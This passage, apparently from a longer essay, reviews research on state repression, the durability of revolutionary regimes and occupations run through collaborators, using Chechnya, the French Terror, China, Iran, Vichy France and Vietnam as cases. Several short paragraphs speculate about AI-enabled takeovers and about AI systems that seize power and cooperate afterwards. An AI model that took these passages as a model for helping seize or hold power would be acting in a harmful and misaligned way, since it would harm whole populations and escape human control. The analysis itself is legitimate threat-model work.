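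Both sides escalate until one reaches a limit, which may be its supply of ammunition or the laws and norms that restrain it. If the rebels reach their limit first and the government keeps going, civilians conclude that helping the rebels is now the more dangerous choice. They can conclude this even when the government has killed more innocent people than the rebels have. The rebels can then no longer replace their losses, and the revolt collapses. If the government reaches its limit first, its violence has only strengthened the rebels. The model therefore implies that rebel violence rises with repression up to a threshold and then falls.

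Zhukov tested this on reports that the Russian human rights group Memorial collected in Chechnya between 2000 and 2012. They cover 35,130 acts of government violence, from arrests to air strikes, and 9,451 acts of rebel violence, grouped by month and by district across 14 districts. He gave less weight to government actions that local conditions made likely, to compare otherwise similar places.

The model that fits the district data best predicts fewer than one rebel attack in a typical district after a month with no government operations, 18 after a month with 100, and fewer than one again after a month with 250. A second model, designed to detect a sudden break in this relationship, estimates that it occurs at 187 operations a month.

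The rising part of this curve has much stronger evidence behind it than the falling part. The average district had 17 government operations a month, so very few months came near 187. The second model predicts 297 rebel attacks a month just below the break, although no district recorded more than 64. A government may also manage 250 operations in a month only where the rebels are already losing or much of the population has fled. Zhukov's adjustments reduce this problem, but they account only for what he could measure.

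Zhukov found the same pattern elsewhere when he ran simpler versions of the analysis on 71 countries, using four datasets of violent events. In the smooth version of the model, rebel violence rose and then fell as repression increased in 94% of the countries in one dataset, and in 85%, 71% and 60% in the others. In between 4% and 12% of countries, it rose without falling. These models control for less than the Chechen ones do, but the same curve appears so often in four separate datasets that it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

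Most governments never get near the threshold, which may be why so much research finds that repression backfires. In the smooth model, the threshold was 5.7 standard deviations above the average monthly level of repression for governments with an unusually large number of secret police agencies, and 11.5 for other governments. Zhukov thinks better information explains the lower threshold. Rebels with foreign backing were somewhat harder to suppress, but the difference was smaller and less certain. Governments that had ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights seem less likely to have reached the threshold, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the model.

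A new ruler's repression can easily provoke dissent instead of silencing it. He has enough force to make enemies, but he lacks the informants to find them and may not have the troops to overwhelm them. The early purges that protect him from a coup can make this worse. If a mass purge leaves his army less able to repress, then on Zhukov's account he may use enough violence to keep a rebellion going but too little to end it.

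AI could change how far a ruler can escalate. Soldiers who refuse to fire on their own people, as Ceaușescu's did in 1989, help keep a government below the threshold. A ruler with an obedient automated force would not face this limit. If AI also identified exactly whom to arrest, he would need far less violence to get the same result. Whether the ruler was human or AI, frightened people's response would still depend on what they thought would keep them alive. Rebels would also still be limited by their need for recruits, unless they too had machines that could fight in their place.

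### When the fear wears off

Crushing a revolt doesn't change what people want. Zhukov argues that a government which wins by repression must keep repressing, because opposition can return as soon as it relaxes. He gives the example of Chechnya, where Russian and Soviet governments tried for two centuries to suppress resistance, including by deporting much of the population. Violence broke out again in the 1990s.

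Arturas Rozenas and Zhukov found a similar pattern in an earlier study of the famine that Stalin's grain seizures caused in Ukraine in the early 1930s. Millions of people died. They compared how harder-hit and less affected communities behaved politically over the next eight decades. The communities that had suffered most behaved more loyally than the others while Moscow could credibly threaten to punish opposition, but opposed Moscow more when that threat weakened.

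Anyone who studied those communities only in the years of Soviet strength would have concluded that mass starvation produced loyalty, while anyone who studied only the later years would have called it a disastrous mistake. Many of the same people had presumably hidden their opinions until then. This may explain some of the contradictory findings that Davenport and Loyle list, since a five-year study can't detect a reaction that takes fifty years.

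It also makes a regime's permanence more important than its cruelty. A dictatorship that expects to weaken someday has a reason to avoid mass violence, because the survivors and their children will remember. If AI let a ruler keep the threat of punishment credible indefinitely, that reason would mostly disappear.

Zhukov's comparison of governments that emerged from civil conflict fits this argument. After 50 years, more than 75% of the governments that had set up new secret police agencies were still in place, compared with 47% of the rest. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the agencies may not explain the whole difference in survival.

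### The Terror in France

The French Terror of 1793 and 1794 shows how well the law of coercive responsiveness can describe a new regime, and where it fails to. The revolutionaries who had overthrown the monarchy were at war with most of their neighbours. They also faced a large rebellion in the Vendée, in western France, and revolts in Lyon, Marseille and Toulon. Special courts sentenced thousands of people to death for crimes against the revolution.

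The historian Donald Greer counted these sentences region by region. Most were in the west and south-east, where the government was fighting armed rebels. There were few executions in the large parts of the country that stayed quiet. On this evidence, the Terror looks like a harsh response to real danger.

In Paris, by contrast, repression intensified in the early summer of 1794, when the government had already defeated the main revolts. A law of 10 June stripped defendants at the Revolutionary Tribunal of their right to defence counsel and left jurors to choose between acquittal and death. Executions in the capital rose to their highest level in the following weeks, even though the government's army won a major victory over the Austrians and their allies at Fleurus on 26 June. They fell sharply only after members of the National Convention, some of whom feared that they would be next, overthrew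 Maximilien Robespierre on 27 July.

Some of the increase came from the government closing most of the provincial courts that spring and sending their cases to Paris. But that doesn't explain why the government made the trials so much harsher just as the war was turning in its favour. By then its leaders were as worried about conspirators in Paris as about foreign armies, and they had the power to decide who counted as a conspirator.

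In a much milder case, the United States between 1948 and 1982, Davenport (2007) found in *Licensing Repression* that threats announced by leaders consistently influenced repression more than actual dissent did. He measured dissent by quarterly counts of strikes, demonstrations, riots and armed attacks, and repression by political bans and mass arrests. He argues that leaders can "license" repression by announcing a threat through official statements, hearings or new laws. The announcement prepares the public for repression and makes it look like protection.

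If that is true of a democracy with courts and a free press, a successor regime should find it even easier. It has usually fought real enemies recently, and few people can point out that those enemies have lost.

### Why repression rarely stops

The Terror lasted about a year. Many campaigns of repression last much longer, even when there is little sign that they are working. Davenport and Loyle studied one such campaign, against the Republic of New Africa, a Black nationalist group that wanted to secede from the United States. They used records from fifteen American police and security organisations, which cover 1968 to 1973 and are detailed enough to place events by street address and hour.

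Davenport and Loyle found two reasons the authorities continued the repression. Officials had a long-term plan to eliminate the group because they saw secession as a threat to the whole political and economic order. Some of those who carried out the repression were also pursuing their own crusade against Black radicals. Under either motive, a raid that failed to reduce the group's activity was a reason to try again. This is a single case from a democracy, but it shows how repression can continue for years without reducing dissent, the goal researchers usually measure.

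Davenport and Appel (2023), in *The Death and Life of State Repression*, extend the argument to severe repression worldwide. They studied about 250 periods of it between 1976 and 2006 and asked what made each one begin, worsen, end and return. They describe repression as "sticky", meaning it changes slowly and adapts poorly to events.

In *Book Talk*, an interview about their book, Davenport and Appel (2022) compare repression to a juggernaut. A small group of political and security officials probably weighs the costs and benefits before it starts. Once committed, these officials listen to one another and dismiss information that contradicts their beliefs. Economic sanctions, public condemnation, international law and military intervention made no clear difference in Davenport and Appel's data. Davenport suggests that sanctions are too weak because they reduce a country's trade or average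 income without necessarily reducing the decision-makers' own wealth.

This is compatible with Zhukov's account of how a government adjusts its violence to what its rivals do. Zhukov studies wars in which both sides are still fighting, while Davenport and Appel study how a ruling group behaves once it has settled on repression, whether or not anyone is still fighting back. A successor regime could well move from the first situation to the second without noticing.

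Preventing severe repression works better than trying to end it, according to Appel. Trade agreements that tie a country to others made such repression less likely to begin but did little to end it. Democratisation, which changes who takes part in decisions, does tend to end it, and non-violent protest can help to bring democratisation about. An AI-enabled takeover would make repression harder to end, because a ruler who relied on machines would need fewer officials, and so would have fewer people around him who might change his mind or tell him that the danger had passed.

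Davenport and Appel are less certain about why democracy helps. Elections may give people enough of a say that they see less reason to threaten the government. Davenport also raises the possibility that some democracies repress less because they have already got rid of their most radical opponents.

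## Why regimes born of violent revolution last

In June 1941, the German army broke through Soviet defences that Stalin had left unprepared despite repeated warnings. He had also purged most of his senior officers a few years earlier, and his policies had starved millions. When colleagues came to his country house, he seemed, by one account, to expect them to arrest him. They left him in charge, and the Soviet regime lasted another fifty years.

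In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, the opening chapter of their book on revolutionary dictatorships, the political scientists Levitsky and Way (2022) think this resilience is typical of regimes that emerge from violent social revolution. Such regimes often ruin their economies and make powerful enemies, and Levitsky and Way argue that having these enemies is a large part of why the regimes last.

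### How much longer they last

*Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) provides the statistical evidence. The researchers started with a list of all 355 authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015. They kept those that took power irregularly and from outside the state, which ruled out elections, successions and military coups. They then dropped those that did not try to transform the social order radically.

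This narrow definition leaves out Nazi Germany, because Hitler came to power through existing institutions, and Atatürk's Turkey, because state officials led the changes. It also leaves out Uganda, where insurgents won a war but did not try to remake society. Only 18 regimes on the list qualify. Levitsky and Way add Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919, where revolutionary governments fell too quickly to make the original list. Seventeen of these 20 regimes were left-wing.

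Revolutionary regimes lasted nearly 40 years on average, compared with 15 years for other regimes, according to Inkstick Media's *Revolutions and Lasting Change, Part II*. About 71% of revolutionary regimes survived for at least 30 years, compared with 19% of the others.

To allow for other differences between countries, Lachapelle and colleagues used a Cox survival model. It estimates a regime's risk of breaking down at a given age, assuming it has lasted that long:

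risk = baseline risk × e^(βR + effects of the controls)

R is 1 for a revolutionary regime and 0 for any other. With controls for wealth, growth, population, and oil and gas, β is about −1.36. Since e^−1.36 is about 0.26, a revolutionary regime has roughly a quarter of the risk of an otherwise similar autocracy. The appendix by Lachapelle and colleagues shows how far this result depends on their choices:

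| Version of the model | β | Risk compared with other autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Economic and population controls | −1.355 | 26% |
| Also controls for regime type (party, military and so on) | −0.932 | 39% |
| Also controls for regime type and communism | −1.017 | 36% |
| Economic controls, adding Finland and Hungary | −1.041 | 35% |
| Economic controls, without the six longest-lived revolutionary regimes | −0.762 | 47% |
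| Without those six, and with controls for regime type | −0.345 | 71% |

The versions also differ in some technical settings. The final estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. This is a harsh test, since removing the longest-surviving third of cases would weaken almost any finding about survival. Controlling for regime type may also hide part of the effect, because revolutions tend to produce party-run regimes. Still, the result depends a lot on a handful of countries.

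### How enemies make a regime stronger

Most revolutionary governments start out weak. The Bolsheviks had almost no forces outside the big cities in October 1917, and Iran's revolutionaries had only a disorganised militia in 1979. Yet revolutionaries often make enemies when a cautious government would look for allies. The Bolsheviks abolished private property and refused to pay Russia's foreign debts, while Castro tried to spread armed revolution across Latin America against Soviet advice. Levitsky and Way attribute this mainly to ideology, because the risks make little sense for someone who only wants to stay in power.

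These policies provoke armed resistance, often with foreign help. A civil or foreign war followed 17 of the 20 revolutions. Levitsky and Way argue that surviving such a war gives a regime three advantages.

A regime born of violent revolution has a united elite, because leaving the ruling party in wartime looks like treason. Leon Trotsky despised Stalin and was the more famous war hero, but he pledged loyalty to Stalin's faction even after it had shut him out.

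A revolutionary regime also has a loyal army. The old army has usually collapsed, so the revolutionaries build a new one and put their own comrades in command. They can place political officers in every unit from the start. Kwame Nkrumah tried to place them in Ghana's existing army, and the officers' resentment contributed to the coup against him. War also makes the new army bigger. Cuba's grew from 5,000 soldiers to 300,000.

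Finally, war gives the government an excuse and the means to destroy rival parties, landowners, independent churches and anyone else who could organise opposition. People may still protest afterwards, but protests are hard to sustain without organisations to support them.

In *The Durability of Revolutionary Regimes* (2013), an earlier version of the theory, Levitsky and Way also listed strong ruling parties as a reason these regimes last. By 2022 they gave parties a smaller role, because strong parties often emerged only after the revolution. Castro governed for six years before he founded Cuba's Communist Party, which barely functioned for another decade.

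The evidence on armies is mixed. Lachapelle and colleagues estimate that revolutionary regimes face about 43% less risk of a coup attempt than other autocracies. But they also estimated how large six revolutionary armies would have been without a revolution, and only Cuba's clearly grew more than expected. China's and Iran's were slightly smaller than the estimates, although the estimates for China are rough. An army's loyalty may therefore matter more than its size.

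### China, 1949 to 1953

The Chinese Communists fought much of their war before they took power. By October 1949, when Mao Zedong proclaimed the People's Republic, they had a huge army and leaders who had survived two decades of war together. They spent the next four years breaking up the rest of the old order.

In the countryside, party work teams organised meetings at which villagers denounced their landlords, then divided up the land. By the official count, about 300 million peasants received some. Estimates of landlords killed range from several hundred thousand to more than a million. Villagers who had taken part also had reason to fear the landlords' return.

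On 10 October 1950, the party ordered a harsher campaign against "counter-revolutionaries", a category that included former Nationalist officials, leaders of secret societies and bandits. Nine days later, Chinese troops crossed into Korea to fight an American-led force. The war made it easy to present domestic opponents as agents of a foreign enemy. Mao suggested executing about one person in every thousand. The party's internal count later came to about 712,000 executions, or 1.3 per thousand people. More than a million others went to prison or labour camps.

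A quota like this makes repression less selective, because officials have to find enough victims even if there are too few real opponents. Mao seems to have worried about this, and in the spring of 1951 he made local officials seek approval from higher up before executing people. But by then the party had enough soldiers and local activists to prevent a general revolt, and according to Zhukov, such strength can make even poorly targeted violence effective.

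The fighting in Korea ended in July 1953, after at least 180,000 Chinese soldiers had died. By then the landlords, warlords, secret societies and foreign churches that had limited earlier governments were gone or powerless. The party was putting teachers and writers through "thought reform", a programme of compulsory study and confession. A few years later, Mao's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, but no rival organisation could turn it into a national uprising, and the army stayed loyal.

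### Iran, 1979 to 2026

A broad movement of religious networks, nationalists and radical political groups overthrew Iran's monarchy, according to The Loop's *The Iran-Israel-US war and the illusion of regime collapse*. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini insisted on an Islamic republic over the objections of many of these allies. Saddam Hussein's Iraq invaded in September 1980. During the eight-year war that followed, Khomeini's government crushed its former allies, and the Revolutionary Guard grew from a militia into a second army.

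Iran's rulers never became as united as China's, but their factions fought one another without abandoning the regime. The regime also survived a difficult succession in 1989, when it changed the constitution because Ali Khamenei lacked the religious rank it required of a supreme leader (Arab Center for Research and Policy Studies, *Did All That Was Solid Melt into Air?*).

The regime then faced a much harder test. Nationwide protests over prices and the collapsing currency began on 28 December 2025 and turned into a challenge to clerical rule. Security forces killed thousands of people in January. On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei, and President Trump called on the Guards to lay down their weapons.

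In March, Asadzade found no credible reports of significant defections from the Guards or the military leadership (*Why the Islamic Republic Still Stands*, 2026). He points out that power in Iran is spread across many institutions, including the Guards, the courts, the clergy and the Basij, a paramilitary force recruited through mosques. Bombing also made some critics of the regime more afraid of foreign occupation than of the government. One woman attended a pro-government rally even though security forces had beaten her at earlier protests.

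Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader on 8 March. By late November he had not appeared in public, although ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* reports that he was issuing written messages. According to the Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader*, six men, mostly current or former Guard commanders, were making the main decisions together. The economy had shrunk by 10% in a year, and an American blockade had cut oil exports to about a sixth of their pre-war level. The authorities had executed nearly 700 people since January.

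All this fits the claim that revolutionary elites hold together under attack. It fits less well with another of Levitsky and Way's claims, that regimes become less able to carry out large public massacres as the founding generation dies. In Iran that generation was still there, so the harder test will come when it is gone. Khamenei had been president during the war with Iraq. Mohsen Rezaei, one of the six, took command of the Guards at 27 during that war, and another of the six was his deputy.

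It is also too early to say that the war strengthened the regime. EA WorldView cautions against comparisons with the 1980s because Iranian society has changed and no living leader has Khomeini's authority. Mojtaba Khamenei's hiding also makes governing harder. The security council's decisions legally need his confirmation, according to Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?*, and the president has complained that Khamenei is difficult to reach.

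### When the war destroys the regime

Radical governments sometimes lose the wars they provoke. Hungary's Soviet Republic took power in March 1919 and fell within five months to Romanian troops backed by the Allies. The Taliban, who first took Kabul in 1996, refused to break with al-Qaeda after the attacks of September 2001, and an American-led intervention drove them from power in Afghanistan. Levitsky and Way note that all four revolutionary regimes that fell this way were in small, exposed countries, but they consider four cases too few to support a firm rule.

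The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975, emptied the cities and caused the deaths of perhaps a fifth of the population. They also attacked Vietnam, which invaded in December 1978 and captured the capital within two weeks. Several commanders from the east of the country, including Heng Samrin and Hun Sen, had fled the regime's purges to Vietnam, and Heng Samrin headed the government that replaced the Khmer Rouge. Cambodia is therefore a poor example for Levitsky and Way, who cite the Khmer Rouge leader Pol Pot, along with Stalin and Mao, as proof that cohesive elites can survive enormous purges without splitting.

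The Taliban returned to power in August 2021 after a twenty-year insurgency. Like the Chinese Communists, they had fought their long war before taking the capital. They announced a general amnesty for people who had worked for the old government. Over the next two years, United Nations monitors documented at least 218 killings of former officials and soldiers. The amnesty may still have persuaded many people not to fight, but it did little to protect people from local commanders who wanted revenge.

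The new Taliban government barred girls from secondary school and later women from universities. By 2024, more than a million girls had lost their schooling. Foreign governments withheld aid and recognition because of these restrictions, and some Taliban leaders opposed them. A deputy foreign minister who publicly criticised the school ban in early 2025 reportedly left the country soon afterwards, but his departure did not split the movement. Levitsky and Way would expect this kind of unity after a long war, though the Taliban's few years in power are only a short test of it.

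### Is it the revolution that matters?

Levitsky and Way's theory can explain a regime's survival by saying that war strengthened it, and its fall by saying that the war was too much for it, so neither outcome counts against the theory. The theory also makes a prediction that is easier to test, which is that revolutionaries who back down to avoid a war, as those in Algeria, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau did, will have weak regimes. The army overthrew the regimes in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau but in none of the other 18 cases. Algeria's regime, however, has lasted since 1962, through a civil war. If durability means survival, the prediction fails in one of the only three countries that test it.

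The measurements are also close to circular. Levitsky and Way count an army as loyal if it makes almost no attempts to overthrow the regime, then use its loyalty to explain why the regime avoids coups. They count an elite as cohesive if its members don't defect, but fear can also keep members from defecting. Levitsky and Way themselves say that fear of creating a rival party paralysed Trotsky and his allies.

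A 2023 review of their book, also titled *Revolution and Dictatorship*, points out that only six of the 20 regimes developed all three advantages. Five were communist, and many scholars would call the sixth, Angola, communist too. The review adds that most of the communist regimes installed in Eastern Europe under Soviet control had the same advantages without a revolution of their own. Communist parties' skill at building dictatorships may explain part of the pattern, but not all of it, because the estimated effect of revolution remains large in the model that controls for communism. The Eastern European regimes also collapsed around 1989, when Soviet protection ended, while those in China, Vietnam and Cuba survived.

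Survivorship bias is another problem, because the data include only movements that were able to defeat or outlast a state. Their organisation might explain both their victory and their long rule. Levitsky and Way reply that revolutions succeed where states are already collapsing, which should make the next regime fragile. This is convincing for Russia and Iran, whose revolutionaries were weak when they took power, but much less so for China, where the party had already built a powerful army.

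Meng and Paine (2022), in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, explain the pattern by power sharing rather than radical policies. They studied African regimes from 1960 to 2017 and found that those founded by rebels broke down less often and had fewer coups than other dictatorships. During a long rebellion, the leader has to give his commanders real control of troops to win battles. After victory, the leader and commanders can trust a deal to share power because they have worked together for years. Rebel regimes were more likely to appoint a defence minister, typically a high-ranking former rebel.

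This would explain why rebel commanders are safer allies than coup plotters, whom dictators purged in Goldring and Matthews's study. Officers who plot a coup may work together for only a few weeks. Both theories could be right, since the wars that follow radical policies also give leaders and commanders time to learn whom they can trust. The theories differ on rebels who win a long war but leave society mostly unchanged. Meng and Paine's argument implies that these rebels' regimes should last, while Levitsky and Way expect them to be less durable than regimes born of social revolution, though often still robust.

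### A takeover without the war

Decades before this research, the political scientist Samuel Huntington observed that ruling parties that won power easily usually withered. An AI-enabled takeover might be over in days. Forethought's fictional Dr Reeves takes the White House with robots, but he has no comrades from a long war or party that fought alongside him.

A ruler with obedient machines may not need a loyal human army. Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* describes two forms of military disloyalty, staging a coup and failing to put down an uprising, and such machines would rule out both. They would also still fire on a crowd when ordered to after the founding generation had died.

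He would need a united elite for as long as he depended on human engineers and officials. They would have joined him out of ambition or fear, without a shared war or creed to hold them together, and could abandon him once he seemed likely to lose. Sudduth finds that coups become less likely for a few years after a successful one, which suggests that he might have some time to replace them. If automating their work took longer than that, he could face the same dangers as an ordinary coup leader, with fewer trusted allies.

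A quick takeover would also leave companies, churches, unions and regional governments intact. Reeves could invent a foreign threat to justify destroying them, much as real wars helped revolutionaries to do. Or he could keep them and rely on AI to watch them, but he would have to keep watching for as long as they existed. The Chinese Communists, by contrast, had little reason to fear the landlord class once they had destroyed it.

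Meng and Paine's argument might also apply to AI systems that took power themselves. Systems with different aims would have more reason to trust one another after a long record of cooperation, but a fast takeover would give them less time to build one. A human resistance could give them a common enemy, but that reason to cooperate would weaken once they had won. Copies with identical aims might cooperate even without a common enemy.

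## Ruling a conquered population through collaborators

A foreign army has few people who could run a local tax office, whereas a revolutionary party usually comes to power with thousands of its own organisers who speak the language and know the country. French and Belgian troops had this problem in January 1923, when they occupied the Ruhr, Germany's centre of coal and steel, to collect unpaid reparations. No army opposed them, but German officials ignored their orders and railwaymen walked off the job, while the government in Berlin funded the strikers. The occupiers had to bring in their own railway crews, and coal deliveries collapsed. The government ended the campaign in September, largely because printing money to pay for it had helped to destroy the currency.

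Most occupiers try to avoid this by finding collaborators, people in the conquered country who work for the occupier or carry out its orders. Some want the occupier to win, but many others are clerks who keep doing their usual work, such as paying pensions.

### What collaborators provide and what they get

A local police officer knows who lives in each building and who has recently disappeared from it. A mayor keeps the registers and hands out ration cards. An occupier could train its own people to do these jobs, but that would take years and a great many people.

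Germany needed few of its own people to control France after defeating it in 1940. Chemins de mémoire's *The services of German repression in Occupied France* puts the number of German officials and police keeping order at about 21,000 in March 1942, in a zone that covered three-fifths of the country. The security police, which included the Gestapo, never had more than 3,000 men there. The French police had about 100,000 officers across the occupied and unoccupied zones, according to Yad Vashem's *French Police*. Over two days in July 1942, they arrested about 13,000 Jews in and around Paris, most of whom the Germans deported to Auschwitz. The German count leaves out combat troops, who could have crushed an open revolt but could not have found that many people at their home addresses so quickly.

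In return, the armistice of June 1940 let the French government keep an army of 100,000 men and control of economic policy. The government, led by Marshal Philippe Pétain, moved to Vichy, in the unoccupied south. The Germans released nearly half of their two million French prisoners of war and used the rest as forced labour, which gave French leaders another reason to cooperate. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) explains that those leaders saw collaboration as a lesser evil than having the Germans seize what they wanted by force.

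Some collaborators also hoped to gain from cooperating. The Wilson Quarterly's *France Under Nazi Rule* (2008) reports that in 1941 French leaders expected Britain to surrender soon and handed over more money and manpower than the armistice required, to win German favour. They could do this and still be nationalists. *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance* (Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro) argues that domestic political rivalries and the international situation kept French nationalism from turning into mass resistance. Many on the French right despised the republic that had just lost the war, and the defeat gave them a chance to replace it.

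Neighbours may also regard collaborators as traitors. Marcum (2015), in *To Dictate the Peace*, accounts for this with a principal-agent model, in which the occupier (the principal) depends on a local elite (the agent) to carry out its wishes, and complying can harm the elite. Marcum uses the model to explain why the United States failed in Iraq between 2003 and 2008, while the powers that occupied France from 1815 to 1818, after Napoleon's defeat, succeeded. On this reasoning, an occupier with overwhelming force can still fail if its demands would ruin the people who have to carry them out.

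Hitler was unwilling to offer collaborators much. In *Hitler's War Aims*, Hirschfeld contrasts him with Japan's wartime leaders, who enlisted Asian nationalists against the unpopular European empires. European fascists such as Vidkun Quisling in Norway and Anton Mussert in the Netherlands demanded a share of power, but Hitler used them as puppets. He admired how Britain controlled 400 million Indians with fewer than 250,000 men, and thought Germany could do the same in Russia. He seems to have overlooked how much of that control depended on Indian soldiers, police and clerks.

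### How Germany made France pay

Germany charged France 400 million francs a day for "occupation costs". Hirschfeld estimated that France paid about ten times what the occupation cost. The Germans also fixed the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, which overvalued the mark by at least half and made French goods cheap for them.

Vichy put the money into a German account at the Banque de France, and German agencies used it to buy what they wanted from French firms. A manufacturer who sold trucks to the German army therefore received francs and had little reason to refuse. The French public later bore the cost, which Vichy financed about 30% through taxes, 36% by borrowing and 34% by creating money. Vichy used price controls and rationing to hold down inflation.

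Occhino and colleagues compare the payments with the size of the French economy:

| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part of the year) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part of the year) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

The GDP figures miss much of the large black market, so the true shares were probably lower. Even so, after adjusting for inflation, the payments came to 111% of France's 1939 GDP. Occhino and colleagues estimate that the payments required a 16% cut in French consumption for twenty years. They also cite the historian Alan Milward's estimate that Germany's revenue from all the occupied countries equalled 40% of what it raised through its own taxes. France supplied 42% of the occupied countries' contribution.

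In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman argues from cases like this that industrial societies are in some ways easier to exploit, because a conqueror has more ways to coerce them and their people have stronger reasons to cooperate. A peasant who grows his own food can hold out longer than a factory worker who needs wages and a ration card. If the conqueror is ruthless enough, Liberman thinks, a conservative estimate is that a conquered economy is worth half as much as a willing ally's. Many liberals had argued, by contrast, that modern nationalism makes conquest unprofitable.

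Danchev asks in *Vassals can be good for you* whether conquest was profitable in places such as Bosnia, Chechnya and Gaza. Liberman could answer that he expects conquest to be unprofitable where the economy is undeveloped or the occupier lacks time or ruthlessness. The point about undeveloped economies is fair, but the one about ruthlessness is less convincing, because any occupier's failure can be blamed afterwards on a lack of will.

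The German record in the east fits Liberman's argument fairly well. In the Soviet Union, the Germans starved and murdered people on a vast scale and took whatever they could carry. According to *Europe Under Occupation*, they still got less from the Soviet Union than from France, which was much smaller. The war had also destroyed far more in the Soviet Union, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of collaboration. But the Germans had given Soviet factory managers and farmers very little reason to keep producing.

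Even in France, collaboration weakened over time. *Broken Sword* describes how many French police officers stayed in their jobs but became disobedient, and some eventually joined open revolt. The occupiers and their allies ended up with a parallel system of police and courts staffed by Nazi sympathisers, who were loyal but far less numerous than ordinary policemen.

### When occupations succeed

In February 2003, the US Army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, said that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand troops. The defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, replied that it wasn't logical for the occupation to need as many troops as the war. Edelstein (2004) introduces *Occupational Hazards*, a study of 24 occupations since the Napoleonic Wars, with this exchange. In a book with the same title, Edelstein (2011) extends the list to 26 and counts only seven as successes.

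Edelstein includes only occupiers who planned to leave, so he omits Germany in wartime France. He judges success by whether the occupier secured its interests and kept the territory from becoming a source of instability, at a reasonable cost. He does not require a stable democracy. He admits that success is hard to score, since most occupations achieve some of their aims.

His explanation starts with the dilemma that an occupier usually needs a long time to succeed, but a long stay provokes nationalist resistance and makes voters at home impatient. The occupier can leave early and risk having to return, or stay and bear too heavy a burden. Time alone is not enough, since the long American occupations of Haiti and the Dominican Republic in the early twentieth century both failed.

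Edelstein identifies three conditions that make people more willing to tolerate a long occupation: they recognise that they need it, usually because war has wrecked their country; they and the occupier fear the same outside enemy; and the occupier makes a believable promise to hand power back.

Western Germany and Japan after 1945 met these conditions unusually well. Both countries were in ruins, and many of their people feared the Soviet Union. The United States had first intended to limit their industry, but because of the Cold War it decided that it needed them as strong allies. The Heritage Foundation's *Post-Conflict Operations from Europe to Iraq* recounts that American intelligence had expected 40,000 or more Nazi guerrillas, but the planned resistance collapsed.

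The occupations of Japan and Germany used local people differently. In Japan, the Americans left Emperor Hirohito on the throne and sent most of their orders through the existing ministries. Germany had no national government left, so the Allies governed directly at first, appointing mayors and regional officials while they screened other officials for Nazi ties. Leaving the old state untouched therefore can't explain why the occupation of Germany succeeded.

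Many Iraqis never accepted that they needed an occupation, and no shared enemy united them with the Americans. Large parts of the population also doubted that the United States would hand power to a truly independent government. The occupiers made things worse by dissolving the army and dismissing many officials, but on Edelstein's account they would have struggled even with the old administration in place.

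*An Occupation with Democratization* reaches a similar conclusion from Japan, Korea, and Germany after both world wars. It finds that democracy is more likely to last after an occupation if there is an outside threat and the occupier credibly protects the new regime from it. But this adds only weak support for Edelstein, because both rely on some of the same cases.

A foreign power might try to avoid the dilemma by replacing the government and leaving. Alexander Downes studied two centuries of such attempts in *Catastrophic Success* (2021) and found that foreign-imposed regime change makes civil war more likely. One reason he gives is that removing a government can break up its army, whose soldiers scatter with their weapons, as happened in Iraq. The other is that the new leader has to please both his foreign backers and his own people, who often want opposite things. He may face a revolt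 if he obeys his backers, and they may remove him if he doesn't.

Foreign powers often intervene in countries that are already unstable, so some of these civil wars might have happened anyway. Statistical adjustments can reduce this problem but not remove it. Downes's second reason is convincing even without the statistics, because any collaborator with real responsibilities faces the same conflict.

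### Did Vichy reduce resistance?

An occupier might face less resistance if it let local leaders govern. This is hard to test because occupiers tend to hand authority to locals in places that are already quiet. Jeremy Ferwerda and Nicholas Miller tried to get around this problem in a 2014 study of the line that divided France in 1940, with the Germans governing to the north and Vichy to the south.

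Ferwerda and Miller argued that the exact route of the line was locally arbitrary. If so, two neighbouring towns might have been alike in 1940 except that one happened to fall under German rule. Ferwerda and Miller used a regression discontinuity design, comparing resistance in places just north and just south of the line. They found significantly less resistance on the Vichy side.

They attributed this to political co-optation. Groups that Vichy brought into government had less reason to resist, while those it shut out, mainly on the left, resisted more. This fits the view that the French right saw the defeat as an opportunity.

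Matthew Kocher and Nuno Monteiro replied in *Lines of Demarcation* (2016) that the route was not arbitrary, because the Germans had drawn it to keep strategically important railways on their side. Resistance fighters often attacked railways, so towns north of the line would have seen more sabotage whoever governed them. Ferwerda and Miller answered that their result holds when they account for the railways.

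The original study also has a timing problem. German troops occupied the southern zone in November 1942, and most armed resistance came after that. Vichy officials kept working there, so the two zones still differed, but by less than the comparison seems to assume. Vichy's economic policies had also applied in both zones almost from the start.

Co-optation is still a plausible explanation for why some French people didn't resist, but the border comparison is too unreliable to show how much difference co-optation made. The case that collaboration helped Germany extract money from France is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on how the border was drawn.

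### Bombing villages in Vietnam

In the Vietnam War, the United States also depended on a local government it could not make secure. South Vietnam was an ally rather than an occupied country, but the Americans needed its village officials to collect taxes, run schools and report on communist guerrillas. American forces also bombed many of the villages where those officials worked.

American planners graded the security of South Vietnamese hamlets by computer. Advisers answered a long list of questions about each hamlet, and an algorithm combined the answers into a score between 1 and 5, then rounded it to a whole number. Hamlets that scored 2.49 and 2.51 were almost equally safe, but the first got a 2 and the second a 3. Planners saw only the rounded grades and bombed hamlets with lower grades more.

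In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin reconstructed the unrounded scores and compared hamlets just above and just below each cut-off. These hamlets had been similar beforehand, so later differences were probably due to the bombing. They found that bombing increased the guerrillas' military and political activity, weakened local government and reduced participation in non-communist civic groups.

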